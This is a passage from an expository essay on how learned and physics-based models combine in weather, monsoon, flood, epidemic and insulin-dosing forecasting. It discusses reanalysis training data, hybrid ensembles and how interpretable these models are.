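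Forecasters adopted this model without being able to trace how it produced its forecasts. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says researchers are still studying why such models produce a particular answer. The National Hurricane Center first tested the model and compared it with other guidance over a season. Forecasters evidently did not require transparency, but they could also consult physical models and made the final forecast themselves.

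Little direct evidence compares NeuralGCM with DeepMind's hurricane model. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) introduces another learned cyclone model and finds that it predicted the tracks of 2020 storms clearly better than NeuralGCM did. But only the cyclone model had been trained on precise storm positions, so the comparison mostly measures the value of specialising.

### The physics inside the training data

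Most learned weather models still depend on a domain model for their training data. AIFS, GraphCast and most similar systems learned from ERA5, a reanalysis that *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes as a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with an earlier version of IFS.

A simplified version of one step in making a reanalysis is:

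recorded value = model forecast + w × (observation − model forecast)

Suppose the physical model predicts 12 °C at some place, a thermometer there reads 14 °C, and the weight w on the reading is 0.6. The reanalysis value is then 13.2 °C, calculated with the same weighted average as in the earlier stream example. Where no instrument is nearby, w is close to zero and the value is mostly the model's forecast. The physical model also keeps wind, pressure and temperature roughly consistent with each other across the map.

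The reanalysis gives a learned forecaster a complete and physically plausible history of the atmosphere that no set of instruments could have supplied. Training on it resembles simulation pretraining, except that observations keep correcting the simulation. These corrections help explain how the learned model AIFS can beat the physical model IFS, even though an older version of IFS produced its training data. The reanalysis takes in new observations every few hours, while an IFS forecast has to run for days without them.

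The learned model also reproduces the physical model's errors. Yuval and colleagues point out that ERA5 gets extreme rain and the daily timing of rain wrong, and that a model trained only on ERA5 will too. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) mentions a known warm bias in ERA5's lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006.

Some researchers have tried to remove the domain model from the data by training on raw observations alone. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes such models as still well behind operational physical systems, although models trained on reanalysis have overtaken those systems. This suggests that the physics in the training data helps a great deal. However, a network trained on raw observations also has to cope with gaps, changing instruments and uneven coverage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the physics.

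Most learned forecasters also need a physical model every time they run. They start from an estimate of the current weather, and *HealDA* (2026) notes that this estimate still comes from traditional systems that combine observations with a forecast from a physical model. ECMWF therefore still needs IFS, its physical model.

Reanalysis also affects scoring, because a model trained on ERA5 may have an advantage when it is evaluated against ERA5. *Towards Fair Comparisons* repeated its tests with ECMWF's operational analyses and got broadly similar results, but those analyses also depend on IFS. Weather station readings are a more independent standard. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), which used them, raw IFS forecasts beat raw AIFS forecasts in all three regions and at all lead times. After statistical correction, AIFS was ahead in the tropics.

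NeuralGCM and AIFS both received physics through their training data, and NeuralGCM's solver supplied more. The two are therefore not a pairing of a hybrid with a pure learner as defined here.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent farmers text messages giving the chance that the monsoon would begin in each of the coming weeks. The forecasts used NeuralGCM and AIFS. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two were chosen from six models with learned components. The team wanted models that could run quickly from current data, had skill several weeks ahead and rarely missed the start of the rains altogether. The ability to inspect a model's physics was not among the criteria. No model was consistently best. GenCast, another DeepMind model, performed well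 but was too slow to test on many past years.

NeuralGCM was trained on 18 years of data, from 2001 to 2018, and AIFS on 44, from 1979 to 2022, yet neither clearly outperformed the other. This does not establish that NeuralGCM is more data-efficient, because the two also differ in resolution, design and source of rainfall data, and nobody trained them on several amounts of data to draw learning curves.

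The usual baseline for monsoon forecasts is the historical record of start dates, which is too easy to beat late in the season. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give an example from around 18°N. If the rains have not begun by 26 June, the fixed historical record gives a 9% chance that they will begin in the next week, because in most years they have already started. A farmer knows they haven't, and taking that into account raises the chance to 42%.

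This simple statistical model beat NeuralGCM's raw probabilities, which were overconfident, and on some measures it also beat the corrected ones at longer lead times. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined the statistical model with rain forecasts from NeuralGCM and AIFS, using a regression that weighted each source differently at each lead time. One week ahead, the combination's probabilities had about 15% lower squared error than the statistical model's.

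That figure covers 2000 to 2024, which overlaps with the years NeuralGCM and AIFS were trained on. The gains were smaller for 1965 to 1978, though the weather data used to start those forecasts may also have been worse. In 2025 the combined system predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance. The farmers received only probabilities, so they used the forecast without relying on anything inside the models.

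### Running both kinds side by side

Weather services have so far kept their physical models and added learned ones. NOAA, the US weather agency, cites speed and lower computing costs as reasons for introducing its learned global models. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as an emulator of the agency's physical model. A third system pools learned and physical forecasts into one ensemble. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that in early tests it consistently beat both the learned and the physical ensemble. The two kinds of model make different errors, which partly cancel out when averaged. Although the pooled system is called a hybrid, neither part affects how the other works, so pooling improves accuracy but doesn't make the learned forecasts easier to understand.

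A closer coupling is at the research stage. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), AIFS first makes a ten-day forecast. IFS then runs with an extra term in its equations that pulls its wind and temperature patterns more than 2,000 km across towards those of AIFS. The physical equations work out the finer detail. NeuralGCM does the reverse, using physics for the large patterns and a network for the small ones. Both divisions can apparently work, so the success of one model is not evidence that physics is needed at the scale where that model uses it.

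### Floods: a network and an editable model

Google and the US National Weather Service have made nearly opposite choices for rivers. Google's public flood warnings use an LSTM, and the version its researchers described in *Nature* in 2024 was trained on records from 5,680 river gauges. The main reason for this choice is that most of the world's rivers have no gauge, and a single network trained on thousands of rivers can make predictions for them without anyone calibrating a model for each. The network has no named stores of water for a user to check. Its inputs include ECMWF's weather forecasts and reanalysis, so physics enters through the data here too.

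The Weather Service's river forecasters mainly use the Sacramento model, an explicit model that divides the soil into upper and lower zones and tracks the water in each. They calibrate it with local flow records, often decades long. Habit and existing software are surely part of the reason they use it, but the model also suits forecasters who are used to adjusting it by hand. This is the clearest case in which experts routinely rely on latent variables, even though the model's soil moisture values don't accurately reflect actual soil moisture.

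Neither organisation's main system is a hybrid with equations inside a learned model. In the research on British rivers, hybrids came close to an LSTM's accuracy but did not exceed it, which may help explain this. An agency with an editable model, or a company with an accurate network, would gain little from switching to one.

### Epidemics: learned rates in a compartment model

In 2020, Google and the Harvard Global Health Institute published COVID-19 forecasts for US states and counties from a parameter-coupled hybrid. Arık, Li and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*. Its domain model divides the population into compartments, such as people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and moves them between compartments at certain rates. In the simplest model of this kind, the number of new infections each day is

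β × susceptible people × infectious people / population

In the hybrid, learned functions called encoders set rates such as β from data about each place. In an almost entirely susceptible population, 1,000 infectious people cause about 200 infections a day if β is 0.2, and about 100 if a lockdown cuts β to 0.1.

Arık and colleagues had only a few months of daily reports from each place, and the amount of testing kept changing. They report that their model forecast more accurately than the alternatives they tested. They call it "explainable by design" and hope this will make it credible to epidemiologists and give policy makers and hospitals confidence in it.

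The reports can't determine all the compartments. Ten deaths a day could come from 1,000 infections with a fatality rate of 1% or from 2,000 with a rate of 0.5%. The encoders could produce either pair of values and predict deaths equally well. Surveys of antibodies in the blood could provide a check on the total number of people infected. Arık and colleagues instead offer explanations that are "qualitatively meaningful", a much weaker standard. Confidence among policy makers wouldn't show that the estimated compartments are correct either, as the experiment with apartment prices suggests.

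Independent evaluations don't single out hybrids. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that a combination of many teams' models gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of US deaths, and that about a third of the individual models failed to beat a naive baseline. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the combination was for most purposes simply the median of the submitted forecasts.

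More recent rankings of hospitalisation forecasts are also mixed. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists a standard time-series model, a set of boosted trees and an explicit epidemic model among the best. These rankings compare whole systems built by different teams, so they don't measure what the compartments contributed to the Google and Harvard model.

### Insulin: a simulator that a regulator accepts

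In drug dosing, unlike weather forecasting, experiments can harm people and data are expensive. Automated insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes are a well-documented example. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms. Its equations describe how glucose enters the blood from food and the liver, and how insulin removes it.

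The simulator's designers checked its latent variables unusually directly, using measurements from about 200 people without diabetes who ate a meal containing chemical tracers. The tracers let them estimate separately how much glucose came from the food and how much from the liver, which they couldn't have done from blood glucose readings alone. They then adapted the equations to type 1 diabetes, for which they had less direct evidence.

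A group at the University of Virginia later trained a neural network to imitate a dosing algorithm based on a model of glucose and insulin. In a pilot trial published in 2024, 15 adults used the network and the original algorithm for 20 hours each, in random order. Their glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and the network needed about a sixth of the computation. The trial was too small and short to establish long-term safety.

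The domain model reduced the need for clinical data because the network could learn from the algorithm's decisions instead of from thousands of patients, but it did not make the network itself transparent. The wearer only needs the dose to be right. It was the engineers and the regulator who relied on the equations, which let them test dosing rules on simulated patients before anyone wore a pump.
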